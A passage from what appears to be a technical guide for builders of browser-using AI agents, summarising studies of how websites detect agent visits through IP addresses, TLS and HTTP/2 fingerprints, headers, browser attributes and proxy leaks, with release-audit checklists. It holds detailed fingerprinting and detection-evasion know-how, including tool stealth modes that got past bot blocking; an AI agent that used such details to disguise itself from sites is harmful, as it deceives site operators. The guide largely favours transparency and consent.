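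Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing features that might identify the source of a visit, such as handshake codes, header order and the User-Agent. The combined score stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the network or the browser version, but it doesn't rule out clues specific to the test site. The behavioural features include which pages the visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run, a clue that another website wouldn't offer.

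Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a change of task by training on two tasks and testing on the third. The F1 for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task they left out, so behaviour on one site is a weaker guide to behaviour on another than the 0.999 suggests. With browser attributes included, the F1 fell only to between 0.93 and 0.97.

ChatGPT Agent showed several different browser fingerprints during Wang and colleagues' study, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions. Because products change, builders should store the version and date with each run and repeat the audit after every upgrade of the browser, framework or model.

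### When most visitors are people

The studies also have a far higher share of agent visits than a normal website would. When nearly all visitors are human, even a small false-alarm rate wrongly flags many of them as agents.

Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits, 1% of them from agents. Its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

| | Visits | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
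| Agents | 1,000 | 990 |
| People | 99,000 | 990 |

If 1% of visitors are browser agents and a detector correctly classifies 99% of agents and 99% of other visitors, half of its flags will be wrong. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would lower that to about 9%. The 1% share is only an illustration. AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to Cloudflare figures cited by Wang and colleagues, but that includes crawlers and chat assistants as well as browser agents.

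Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still raised about one false alarm per hundred harmless events. Only rare exceptions had a rate as low as one in a thousand.

None of the three agent studies recorded enough people to show that its false-alarm rate was even as low as 1%. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. Wang and colleagues tested on about 110 human sessions, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a rate of nearly 3%, or higher because each student contributed several sessions. Fayolle and colleagues had only 40 human visits in total, or about eight in each test.

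False alarms matter more to some sites than to others. A shop that turns away a real customer for every agent it stops will lose sales, so it has good reason to wait for strong evidence. An attacker who plants hidden text for agents loses very little if some people get the page too, because they won't see the text. The risk of false alarms therefore protects agents from cautious shops much better than from attackers.

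A site's reluctance to turn away customers doesn't protect an agent that sends a value never found in people's browsers. A site that finds "HeadlessChrome" in a request header can act on it with almost no risk of turning away a customer. In an audit, one such value deserves attention before a dozen small timing differences, unless the builder is sending it on purpose to identify the agent.

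## Check the network identity: addresses, proxies and connection handshakes

An audit should start with the network, because that is where a site can first refuse a visit. A proxy replaces the browser's IP address, but it normally passes the encrypted connection through without decrypting it, so the site still receives the browser's own handshake.

### What an address gives away

Lookup services estimate an address's location and label its type and reputation, but the labels aren't always right. Every ChatGPT Agent visit that Fayolle and colleagues recorded came from Cloudflare's network, yet the lookup service they used labelled only 88% of the addresses as hosting.

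The agent's apparent location affects the user even if the site allows agents. If a cloud agent working for someone in Paris uses a home internet connection in Ohio, a shop may show it American prices and delivery options.

A server can also estimate a visitor's distance without any lookup. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes a method that takes half the round-trip time of the first packets, multiplies it by the speed of light in fibre, and divides by an allowance for detours. In its example, half the round trip took 2,449 microseconds:

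2,449 × 0.128 miles ÷ 1.6 ≈ 195 miles

The true distance was 194 miles. The 1.6 is an estimate, so the firm upper limit is the figure without it, about 313 miles.

The same packets carry a counter, the TTL, that each router lowers by one. Windows starts it at 128, while macOS and Linux start it at 64. Crawl4AI, a crawling tool in Fayolle and colleagues' study, sent a User-Agent naming Windows from the researchers' Linux laptops, and a site that checked the counter could have noticed the mismatch. If the browser connects through a proxy, both measurements describe the proxy. But the browser itself still has to reply in the encrypted handshake, so a site that times both the initial connection and that handshake may notice the extra distance.

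### Which networks the agents used

Fayolle and colleagues compared the addresses of local and cloud agents:

| Agent | Networks (ASNs) | Addresses marked as hosting | Addresses marked as abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agents | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1 | 88% | 14% |
| Browser Use, cloud | 35 | 2% | 2% |
| Skyvern, cloud | 34 | 1% | 0% |
| Browser Use, cloud, stealth mode | 3 | 98% | 98% |

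The local agents all used the researchers' own network, so a website couldn't use the address to distinguish them from one another or from the people in the study. ChatGPT Agent connected directly from a data centre. Its address indicated that the visitor was probably a machine, but the network belonged to Cloudflare, not OpenAI.

Browser Use and Skyvern sent their cloud browsers through residential proxies in the United States, which explains why so few of their addresses looked like hosting addresses. Browser Use's stealth mode instead connected from data-centre addresses with poor reputations. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company intended this. On their test sites, Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot blocking stopped the stealth version but let the ordinary cloud version through. Builders should check the exit address again after changing a setting like stealth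 mode, because the change may also affect the route.

### One address can stand for many people

A site that blocks an IP address may block many visitors, because many households can share one address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this sharing is, using a week of hourly request counts from a large content delivery network. One household's traffic comes in bursts, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily curve, so the researchers looked for addresses with that curve. In their tests on one American provider, about 75 subscribers were enough to produce it consistently.

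Such addresses made up less than 2% of the active ones but carried more than 40% of all traffic. Most of that traffic came from internet providers that share one address among many customers. Another 14% came from cloud networks, largely from proxy services used by ordinary people. A site that blocks every cloud address will therefore block some people too.

This sharing helps an agent blend in, but it also lets strangers affect how sites treat the agent. Another customer of the same proxy who tries stolen passwords can get the address blocked before the agent uses it.

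### Reading a JA4 code

A JA4 code summarises the Client Hello in three sections. Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* sets out the format. On Fayolle and colleagues' laptops, an ordinary Chrome 144 used by a person produced this code on new connections over TCP:

`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `t` | The connection uses TCP; `q` would mean QUIC, a newer transport that browsers use for HTTP/3 |
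| `13` | The client supports TLS 1.3 |
| `d` | The message names the site the client wants |
| `15` | It offers 15 cipher suites (encryption methods) |
| `16` | It carries 16 extensions (optional features) |
| `h2` | The client's first choice of web protocol is HTTP/2 |
| `8daaf6152771` | A shortened hash of the cipher suites, after sorting |
| `d8a2da3f94cd` | A shortened hash of the extensions, after sorting, and related details |

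A person can read the first section without decoding it. If the protocol field is `00`, the client didn't propose a web protocol, and APNIC notes that such a client may not be a browser. But proposing one doesn't prove that a client is a browser, since plenty of household devices use HTTP/2.

Programs built on the same encryption library often share a code, as most programs written in Go do. Keeping the code's sections separate allows partial matches. APNIC describes a scanner that kept changing one cipher to avoid recognition. This changed only the middle section of its code, so an analyst could still track the scanner by the other two.

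### The HTTP/2 settings

Shuster (2017), in *Passive Fingerprinting of HTTP/2 Clients*, proposed summarising how a client opens an HTTP/2 connection as a fingerprint with four parts. A recent Chrome produces:

`1:65536;2:0;4:6291456;6:262144|15663105|0|m,a,s,p`

The first part lists numbered settings, such as setting 4, which is how many bytes the server may send in reply to one request before it has to wait. The second part gives the increase in the equivalent limit for the whole connection. The third records any messages that rank requests by priority, and a zero means there were none. The letters at the end give the order of the four fields that begin each request: method, authority (the site's name), scheme and path.

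Other programs choose different values. In Shuster's examples the download tool curl set the per-request limit to 1,073,741,824 bytes, about 170 times Chrome's figure.

LRZ, a German supercomputing centre, has a public page that shows visitors their HTTP/2 fingerprint. The server computes it without running any script in the browser. LRZ advises against changing the default values, because unusual ones make a client easier to single out.

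Chrome has long given different priority weights to different kinds of file, so an auditor should compare requests for the same file before treating a weight as a trace of the agent. Kang and colleagues found that the third request on Browser Use's connections had a weight of 220, while the other five agents used 256. They suggest that a different build of Chrome or an operating system setting caused this, but Browser Use may have requested a different kind of file third. Shuster's slides show an ordinary Chrome 62 requesting a style sheet with a weight of 220.

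### Why cloud agents stand out

A local agent usually uses the handshake of the browser it controls, as the earlier comparison of scores showed. Cloud agents run in uniform environments, so any unusual feature appears in nearly every customer's visits.

ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case. All 65 of its recorded handshakes had the same code, which no other tool produced. It offered 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions, while Chrome offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions. One of ChatGPT Agent's extensions also appeared in the study's handshakes from curl, wget and Scrapy, but in none from Chrome or Firefox. Fayolle and colleagues think OpenAI may have wanted to support older websites. A relay that opens its own encrypted connection to the site would also explain the difference, because the site would receive the relay's handshake instead of the browser's.

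Changing network addresses may not stop a site from linking an agent's visits. Browser Use's cloud service visited from 35 networks, but 126 of its 128 connection handshakes had the same code. A site could group the visits by that code and ignore the addresses.

APNIC listed this code for Chrome in 2023, but Browser Use's cloud browsers identified themselves as Chrome 144. On the researchers' laptops, Chrome 144 used a newer extension in place of one in that code. The cloud service may have been running an older browser under a newer name, or a browser with altered settings. Either way, a site could detect the difference by comparing the code with what Chrome 144 normally sends.

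None of the three cloud agents used QUIC, though Claude's extension used it for 121 of its 124 recorded connections. Ordinary web proxies carry only TCP, which would explain the lack of QUIC in Browser Use and Skyvern. A lack of QUIC is a weak sign by itself, because many office networks block it too. The difference in QUIC use also makes some codes look more distinctive than they are. About half of Skyvern's connections had the same code as the human-operated Chrome. The rest had a code unique to Skyvern, but it differed only by the handshake extension that a browser adds when it resumes an earlier session. The laptops' Chrome browsers resumed their sessions over QUIC, which gives a different code, so an ordinary Chrome on a network without QUIC might well have matched Skyvern.

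Small differences between browser builds also matter. Fayolle and colleagues ran two automation libraries, Puppeteer and Playwright, with slightly different builds of Chromium 145. Puppeteer's build sent one extra extension, which made all its codes unique in the study.

The best reference for an audit is the same version of the same browser, installed normally and connected to the same test site without a proxy. If the agent's handshake differs from the reference, the builder should check the browser build and any relay that decrypts traffic. Using a current, unmodified browser removes most of these differences and provides security fixes. Handshakes change as browsers update their encryption libraries, so the reference needs updating too.

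### What cipher order reveals about the host

JA4 sorts the cipher suites before hashing them, which discards the order in which the browser offered them. That order can reveal something about the machine. Kang and colleagues kept the original messages and found that their six agents fell into two groups:

| Order of the TLS 1.3 ciphers | Agents | Share of connections |
|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20, AES-128, AES-256 | AutoGen, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT | 93–100% |
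| AES-128, AES-256, ChaCha20 | Browser Use, Skyvern | 99–100% |

The likely cause is the processor. AES is fast on processors with special instructions for it, and ChaCha20 is usually faster on those without. Chromium lists AES first if it detects these instructions and ChaCha20 first otherwise. Most recent desktop processors have them, but a virtual machine or container may hide them from the browser, so a visitor that claims to be a new desktop computer but lists ChaCha20 first is slightly odd.

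This is a trait of the host, so the same agent could change groups if its operator moved it to another machine. On a Linux host with an Intel or AMD processor, builders can check whether software can use the AES instructions by looking for `aes` among the processor features listed in `/proc/cpuinfo`. The instructions are worth turning on anyway because they make encryption faster.

Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical at the network level, and suggest that they may share infrastructure. A shared test set-up could also explain the similarity, because developers who use these models through an API normally supply the browser. ChatGPT's handshakes in this study mostly resembled Chrome's, unlike the unusual ones that Fayolle and colleagues recorded from OpenAI's own cloud product. Builders can't assume that a vendor's model always has the same network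 fingerprint.

### Requests that don't come from the browser

An agent with an ordinary browser can still reveal itself through connections made by another program. In Kang and colleagues' data, 13% of Skyvern's connections sent the four opening HTTP/2 fields in the order authority, method, path, scheme. No other agent did this, and Chrome uses a different order. About 3% of AutoGen's connections offered 31 cipher suites in an order typical of OpenSSL, a library that many command-line tools and Python programs use. In both cases, a client other than the browser had probably contacted the site.

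Fayolle and colleagues observed the same behavior in OpenClaw. It normally used Chrome, but in one recorded case a Python program made the request, and its handshake matched curl's.

A stray request like this can expose the host's real address even when the browser uses a proxy, because the browser's proxy settings don't automatically apply to a Python program running beside it. To find such requests, the auditor can group everything that arrived under a run's unique URL by address, JA4 code and HTTP/2 fingerprint. Chrome normally produces several JA4 codes, but any code that the reference browser never produces needs an explanation. The usual remedy is to have the browser fetch the page or file, or to remove the stray request if the agent doesn't need it.

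The extra request may also come from the vendor's own servers. Wang and colleagues found this while testing whether Cloudflare's free tools would block their seven agents. They turned on two controls, one that blocks particular AI crawlers and assistants and one that blocks AI crawlers as a group, and had each agent try the study's three tasks.

Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Its directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent had identified itself. The other six agents completed the tasks, but Cloudflare blocked some separate requests during three agents' runs:

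- With Claude's extension, it blocked requests from ClaudeBot.
- With Perplexity's Comet browser, it blocked requests from Perplexity-User.
- With ChatGPT Agent, it blocked some requests from ChatGPT-User.

The ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User requests came from the providers' servers, not from the computer running the browser. These requests identified the vendor, although blocking them didn't stop the agents. Claude's extension uses the user's own connection, but a request from Anthropic's servers revealed the company's involvement.

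How much a site can conclude from this depends on the page. On the researchers' site, every run had its own random URL, so a second request for that URL was almost certainly related to the first. The two requests would be hard to connect on a newspaper's home page, but much easier on an unusual address, such as a search for a particular flight on a particular day. These requests also suggest that the provider's servers receive the addresses of pages the user visits, which a builder may need to mention in a privacy notice.

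### Leaks around a proxy

A proxy hides the host's address only if all the relevant traffic goes through it. Builders can test the common exceptions on their own site:

| Possible leak | How to test it | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| WebRTC, the browser's system for video calls | Have a page script open a WebRTC connection to a STUN server (one that reports the address it sees) run by the tester | The STUN server logs an address other than the proxy's |
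| DNS, which turns site names into addresses | Give each run a new subdomain and log which resolver asks the tester's name server about it | The query comes from the host's network or internet provider |
| IPv6, the newer address system | Put a small image on a server that has only an IPv6 address | The image request arrives from the host's own IPv6 address |
| Time zone | Compare the browser's time zone with the location of the exit | The two are in different regions |

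WebRTC can leak an agent's real IP address because it uses UDP when it can, and most web proxies don't carry UDP. The browser may then send that traffic around the proxy, and a page can trigger this without asking for camera or microphone permission. Chromium's `disable_non_proxied_udp` policy stops this, with no downside for an agent that never makes video calls.

With a correctly configured web proxy, the proxy looks up the site's name. DNS leaks are more likely if the builder uses a system-wide tunnel that doesn't carry DNS traffic, or runs a helper program that looks up names itself. The resolver's address can reveal the cloud provider or country behind the proxy, though it doesn't identify the exact host. Each test needs a fresh subdomain, because a resolver that has stored an earlier answer won't send a new query.

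An IPv6 leak typically happens when a tunnel covers only the older IPv4 system. It can reveal more than an IPv4 leak because a provider typically gives each IPv6 customer a separate block of addresses. Hsu and colleagues found far fewer heavily shared addresses in IPv6 than in IPv4. The builder should send IPv6 through the tunnel or turn it off on the host.

A script on the page can read the browser's time zone and compare it with the location of the IP address. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern reported New York time on a Mac where the other agents reported Los Angeles time. Manus reported UTC, a common default on servers. Travellers and people using VPNs also have mismatches, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the visitor is an agent. It can also cause mistakes, such as booking a table for the wrong hour. The agent should use the time zone its task requires and, if the builder has a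 choice, an exit in the same region.

All these tests should run on the production host, with the same proxy and container settings that customers' tasks use. An office laptop may have no IPv6 address, so a test there could miss an IPv6 leak.

### Compare the possible exits

Builders can send an agent's traffic out in four main ways: from address ranges the AI company publishes, from ordinary cloud addresses, over the user's own internet connection, or through a residential proxy. Some AI companies publish the ranges their bots use so that sites can recognise them.

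| Exit | What the address exposes | Who else affects its reputation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own published range | The operator | Only the operator's customers | The operator controls it |
| General cloud range | A hosting company, and probably automation | Other tenants of the cloud | A known hosting company |
| User's own line | The user's provider and rough location | The household, and sometimes many other subscribers | The user's own contract |
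| Residential proxy | A stranger's provider and rough location | The proxy's other customers | Depends on the supplier, and can be hard to verify |

Sites can easily block an address range that the operator publishes, but they can also judge the operator by its own traffic alone. The user's home connection usually has the best reputation, but it links the agent to the household, so a site that blocks the agent may also block the family's other devices. General cloud addresses are cheap and make the traffic's origin clear, but a site may treat the agent as badly as the worst-behaved customer on nearby addresses.

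Residential proxies look the most like ordinary visitors but raise the most serious question of consent. Some suppliers pay people to share their connection. Others put proxy code into free apps whose users may not understand what they have agreed to, or use devices infected with malware. If a site reports or blocks the address, the device's owner bears the consequences.

In January 2026 Google announced that it had disrupted IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, partly through legal action against the domains that controlled its devices. Google said that many owners didn't know their devices were in the network, and that the disruption removed millions of devices from it. Proxy companies resell one another's addresses, so the disruption could affect customers who had never heard of IPIDEA.

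An agent service that depends on such a network can suddenly lose its exits. Before using a supplier, the builder should ask how device owners gave consent and which other networks the supplier resells. The same questions apply to a hosted browser service, which may turn on residential proxies without the builder choosing them.

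## Check the browser's reported attributes and request headers

A residential proxy changes the IP address a site sees, but the browser's attributes still describe the computer it runs on. The request headers also describe the browser, so a site can compare them with the attributes.

### Attributes that give away the host

A script can read most attributes with a single line of code. To detect a font, it asks the browser to draw text in that font and measures the text's width. If the width differs from that of the same text in the browser's fallback font, the computer has the font.

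Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a font list containing only Calibri. Fayolle and colleagues recorded the same core count and the same 1280 × 960 screen on their own test sites. Very few personal computers have 13 cores, but a cloud operator can give a virtual machine any number. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the agent sometimes reported a Linux system and sometimes a Mac, but the core count and font list stayed the same. A real Mac comes with many fonts, and Calibri is a Microsoft font. Some Linux systems substitute a lookalike when a page asks for Calibri, so the runs that reported a Mac may have used a Linux server too.

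Manus reported six cores, 4 GB of memory, the UTC time zone, a 1280 × 1100 screen that supported ten simultaneous touches, and none of the fonts on the list. Few people browse on a Linux computer with a touchscreen and none of those fonts.

Other cloud services reported different core counts. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, Skyvern reported 32, and Browser Use's cloud browsers reported from 2 to 64. A container may report all of a server's cores even if it can use only a few.

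Graphics can also reveal that a browser is running on a server. Many servers have no graphics card, so the browser draws pages in software, and a script can often read that software's name through WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics. Fayolle and colleagues left graphics tests to future work, but a builder can easily add one to the test page.

**Permission states.** A page can check whether it has permission to use the camera, the user's location, notifications and other features. An ordinary Chrome usually returns "prompt" for the camera, meaning it would ask the user. Browser Use returned "denied" for most of these checks. With ChatGPT Agent and Crawl4AI, most of the checks failed, as if the browser lacked the features. These results depend mainly on how the software starts the browser, so they can expose an agent even when it runs on its user's own computer.

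Otherwise, local agents mostly report the attributes of the user's machine. On Wang and colleagues' MacBook, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's extension gave the same fingerprint. Perplexity's Comet differed slightly. Its text measured larger on the Mac, and on Windows it reported the font Gill Sans, which Claude's extension and Browser Use reported only on the Mac.

### Overrides that don't fit the machine

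Skyvern also ran on that MacBook, but it replaced some of the machine's values with its own:

| Reported value | Skyvern | Other local agents on the same Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1920 × 1080 | 1440 × 900 |
| High dynamic range (HDR) | No | Yes |
| Colour range | sRGB | P3, which is wider |
| Plugins | None | Chrome's default PDF plugins |
| Time zone | New York | Los Angeles |

Skyvern reported the same replacement values on Linux, so they probably come from its own settings. These values made Skyvern the easiest local agent to recognise on that Mac. Some of them could belong to a real Mac with an external monitor, but an empty plugin list is unusual in desktop Chrome.

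Crawl4AI's overrides were easier to catch. Its User-Agent usually named the wrong operating system and a version of Chrome older than the real browser, Chromium 145. Its stealth mode also added false referrers, headers indicating that the visitor had followed a link from another website. When a page checked the notification permission, stealth mode returned "default", which isn't a valid permission state. A programmer may have copied the word from an older browser interface for notifications, which does use it.

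On Fayolle and colleagues' sites, Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past Cloudflare's bot blocking, which stopped its ordinary mode, but failed against reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, which let the ordinary mode through.

### Headers that contradict each other

Chromium browsers identify themselves twice in each request to a secure site, once in the User-Agent header and once in a set of headers called client hints. The client hints have names that begin with `Sec-CH-UA`, and they list the browser's brand and version. Scripts can also read this information through `navigator.userAgentData`. If a builder edits only the User-Agent, it may no longer match the client hints.

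Kang and colleagues compared the headers of six agents:

| | AutoGen | Browser Use | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT | Skyvern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser most often named in the User-Agent | Edge | Headless Chrome | Headless Chrome | Chrome |
| Client hints contain "HeadlessChrome" | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept-Language present | 3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Requests flagged for Sec-Fetch values | 0% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

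AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, had the clearest contradiction. Its User-Agent identified the browser as Microsoft Edge, but its client hints identified it as headless Chrome. Setting a fixed User-Agent string on a headless browser would produce this mismatch.

Browser Use had the opposite problem. Its User-Agent often named headless Chrome, while its client hints named an ordinary Chromium 128. Kang and colleagues counted this as coherent because both describe the same family of browser. But a site can still flag the browser by finding the word "Headless" in the User-Agent alone. Version 128 dates from 2024, and running an old browser is also a security risk.

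The Accept-Language header lists the user's preferred languages. Ordinary browsers send it with nearly every request, but headless Chromium may leave it out if the software that starts it doesn't set a language. Without the header, a site may also show the page in the wrong language.

AutoGen also sent a `Pragma` header. This is an old standard header that browsers send when caching is off, although Kang and colleagues describe it as non-standard. Playwright turns caching off when a program intercepts the browser's requests, which could explain why AutoGen sent the header.

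Skyvern's headers looked the most like an ordinary browser's, but its JavaScript values had not matched the machine it ran on in Wang and colleagues' study, so an audit has to check both the headers and the JavaScript values.

### Check the Sec-Fetch rules against the specification

Browsers send up to four `Sec-Fetch` headers that describe how a request came about. `Sec-Fetch-Dest` shows what the request is for, such as a document or an image. `Sec-Fetch-Mode` shows the type of request, and `Sec-Fetch-Site` shows how the page that made the request is related to its target. `Sec-Fetch-User` appears only when a person's action triggered the navigation. If someone clicks a link to another page on the same site, the browser sends `document`, `navigate`, `same-origin` and `?1`, in that order.

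Kang and colleagues flagged 89% of Browser Use's requests because these values formed combinations that, in their view, no real browser would send. They used four rules, which can be compared with W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2020), a draft from the web's main standards body:

| Rule for flagging a request | Does it fit the specification? |
|---|---|
| An image has the `Site` value `none` | Yes. `none` is only for navigations that the user starts directly, for example from the address bar or a bookmark. |
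| A navigation lacks `User: ?1` | No. Browsers send this header only if the user triggered the navigation. |
| A request in `cors` mode has a `Dest` other than `empty` | Only for requests that a script makes with `fetch()` or similar. A web font also uses `cors` mode and has the `Dest` value `font`. |
| The pair of `Mode` and `Dest` is unknown | It depends on the list of valid pairs. The 2020 draft includes a mode called `nested-navigate`, but current browsers send `navigate` for embedded pages. |

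The second rule is wrong because a browser must omit the Sec-Fetch-User header when something other than the user triggers the navigation, according to MDN Web Docs' reference page *Sec-Fetch-User*. Kang and colleagues' prompt told every agent to go directly to each address, so a missing header could have been correct. The other five agents had no violations, so their navigations must have included the header. Browser Use may have opened pages with a different command.

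The paper gives one total for all four rules, so the 89% isn't a reliable estimate of how many requests were impossible. Browser Use still differed from the other agents, and a site could use that difference without knowing its cause.

If some of its image requests really did have the value `none`, a setting that adds the same headers to every request may be the cause. Automation software can change `Sec-Fetch` headers, although page scripts can't. A builder who copies the headers from a page load and applies them to every request will also send them with requests for images and fonts. The test site should use HTTPS, because browsers don't send these headers to ordinary unencrypted sites.

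### Shared headers probably came from a shared set-up

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had the same values in every row of the header comparison. Using headers alone, Kang and colleagues' classifier had F1 scores of 0.56 for Claude, 0.44 for ChatGPT and 0 for Gemini. The matching values, like the similar handshakes, could result from infrastructure that the vendors share or from the researchers' own set-up, and the headers suggest it was the set-up.

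Kang and colleagues used the developer tools for Claude and Gemini. With these tools, the developer normally chooses the browser, and the headers come from that browser.

Like the other three, AutoGen nearly always had "HeadlessChrome" in its client hints and no Accept-Language header, even though it is a separate open-source framework. A similar underlying headless browser would explain the pattern in all four.

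The vendors' own products looked different in Fayolle and colleagues' study. Claude's extension and ChatGPT Agent both had User-Agents that named an ordinary Chrome, and the versions and operating systems differed. If the shared headers belonged to the vendors, these products should have sent them too. The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT, because Kang and colleagues may have used a later OpenAI product that runs its own browser.

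A builder can find out where a particular agent's headers come from by changing one part at a time. If the headers stay the same with another model and change with another browser, they come from the browser.

### Header order may come from the logging server

Kang and colleagues also found that agents almost never sent their headers in the same order twice. Browser Use produced 209 different orders in 210 page loads, and Skyvern produced 206. They suggest that agents rearrange the headers as part of their reasoning about the task. This is hard to believe, because the model's output determines what to click or type, while the browser's network code writes the headers.

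The logging server could have caused this. Kang and colleagues wrote it in the programming language Go, whose standard web library stores headers in a table that doesn't preserve their order. Go deliberately varies the order in which a program reads such a table, so if the server read the headers this way, identical requests would appear to have different header orders. The four opening HTTP/2 fields, which the server extracted separately, were mostly in the same order.

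The people in the human baseline all used one laptop, so their headers should appear in only a few orders. If the log shows about 200 orders for them too, the logger is at fault. Kang and colleagues state that the order is stable when people browse, but they compare header orders only for the six agents.

The classifier results are indirect evidence against the idea that people had one fixed header order while the agents had hundreds. That difference should have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the classifier identified people from headers alone with an F1 score of 0.952. Removing header order, the User-Agent and several related features lowered the score only to 0.938. This evidence is weak because the classifier may have made poor use of the order codes.

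Builders should test their own logger before they trust a result like this. They can send the same request 20 times with curl, which keeps its headers in a fixed order. If the header order varies in the log, the logger has to record the headers before the web library stores them.

### Why two studies scored browser attributes differently

Using browser attributes alone, Wang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of 0.82, or 0.80 with human visitors excluded, while Fayolle and colleagues' classifier scored 0.93. The difference depends largely on which agents shared a computer and what the researchers recorded.

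All of the confusion in Wang and colleagues' test involved Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's extension, which shared a fingerprint on the MacBook. Every Atlas run had that fingerprint, so the classifier labelled it as Atlas. It therefore got the Mac runs of the other two wrong, which were about half of Claude's runs and a third of Browser Use's. Claude and Browser Use also shared a fingerprint on the Windows laptop. Claude had more runs there, so labelling them all as Claude would have been the best guess, at the cost of another third of Browser Use's runs. The expected errors, as a share of all seven agents' runs, are:

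(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 7 ≈ 17%

The classifier actually missed 18%. Nearly all the errors can therefore be explained by three similar browsers on the same two computers.

Fayolle and colleagues also ran their local agents on shared computers, but their classifier could still tell the agents apart. It confused only Browser Use's cloud service with that service's stealth mode. If those counted as one product, its score would be close to 1.

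One reason is that Fayolle and colleagues recorded permission states and request headers, while Wang and colleagues used FingerprintJS, which collects neither. The choice of agents also helped. Skyvern was the only one using Edge, Crawl4AI sent odd User-Agent strings, and ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Some of the difference may also come from the laptops. At least 45% of the human visits reported a 2560 × 1440 screen, perhaps because someone had plugged in a larger monitor, while the local agents mainly reported 1920 × 1080 on the same two machines. OpenClaw also reused one cookie across its visits, so a classifier given the cookie's value could have recognised OpenClaw from that alone. Neither the screen size nor the cookie would help another website identify these agents.

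The two studies agree about cloud agents, so a builder should assume that a site can recognise the service from these attributes. For a local agent in an ordinary browser, recognition depends largely on what the site collects. Fonts and processor core counts mostly describe the user's computer, but permission states and altered headers can reveal the agent.

### Identical browsers hide customers but mark the vendor

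The uniformity that gives a cloud service away also makes its customers hard to tell apart.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each visitor's fingerprint varied using normalised entropy, which is 0 if every run has the same fingerprint and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all the fingerprints observed. To make the results easier to compare, the last column below gives the equivalent number of equally common fingerprints for each score. For ChatGPT Agent, this is 7^0.51, or about 2.7.

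| Visitor | Different fingerprints | Share with the most common one | Normalised entropy | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1 | 100% | 0.00 | 1 |
| Manus | 5 | 97% | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 | 64% | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| Browser Use | 4 | 41% | 0.79 | 3 |
| Claude's extension | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 2 |
| People | 57 | 12.5% | 0.95 | 47 |

An agent can get a high entropy score without varying its fingerprint. Claude's extension scored 1.00 because the researchers divided its runs equally between two computers. Comet and Skyvern also scored 1.00, with two fingerprints each.

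Any two Manus runs had at least a 93% chance of sharing a fingerprint, so a site would have had trouble telling them apart. But no other visitor in the study had any of Manus's fingerprints, so the site could easily have identified the product. Wang and colleagues started all the runs themselves, and fingerprints might vary more across different customers.

This protection also depends on the number of customers. If a small site gets one visit a week from a particular agent service, its operator may reasonably guess that the same customer is returning. Cookies can remove the protection altogether, and Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw kept cookies across sessions.

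Varying the attributes doesn't necessarily help. Browser Use's cloud browsers reported many different core counts but consistently refused the same permissions. A site could recognise the service by those permissions and use the core count to divide its sessions into smaller groups. If a customer keeps returning to the same host, the variation makes that customer easier to follow.

Uniformity is the better choice for most cloud services because it protects customers from tracking, and a site has a fair claim to know which service is visiting. A local agent should keep the user's ordinary browser values, because any change could distinguish the user from other people with the same kind of computer.

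### Fix the configuration and test every release

Builders can remove most contradictions by starting with a current, ordinary browser and changing as little as possible. The User-Agent, client hints and plugin list should keep the browser's own values. If the agent doesn't need headless mode, running the browser with a window also avoids the mismatched "Headless" labels. Builders who want sites to know that the visitor is automated can declare it in a signature, which doesn't have to describe the host.

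Builders do need to choose some settings deliberately. The time zone and language should suit the user's task. Builders should set the language through the browser's own locale setting, so that the Accept-Language header normally matches the value that scripts read. A cloud service should give all its hosts the same screen size, core count and fonts. Ordinary fonts also make pages look right in the agent's screenshots.

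An update can undo this work, so these checks belong in every release audit. The builder can compare the results with those from the previous release and from an ordinary copy of the same browser.

| Check | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| User-Agent, client hints and `navigator.userAgentData` | They name the same browser, main version and operating system, including inside embedded pages |
| Accept-Language and `navigator.languages` | Both are present and begin with the same language |
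| Time zone | It matches the task's setting |
| `Sec-Fetch` headers | They match the ordinary browser's for the same kind of request, started in the same way |
| Permission states and plugins | They match the ordinary browser's, apart from changes the builder has documented |
| Cores, memory, screen, graphics and fonts | They are the same on every cloud host |
| Other headers | None appears that the ordinary browser doesn't send, apart from a deliberate signature |

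The test should cover every type of host in use, since testing only one machine would not have shown that Browser Use's core counts ranged from 2 to 64. If a value changes, builders should delay the release until they find the cause.

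## Find the scripts and page changes that the agent injects

A browser that passes all the release checks can still reveal the agent once the agent starts working, because the automation layer often adds its own code and markings to the page. Websites can use these additions to tell apart agents that share a browser fingerprint. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's extension shared one on Wang and colleagues' MacBook.

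### Why agents change pages

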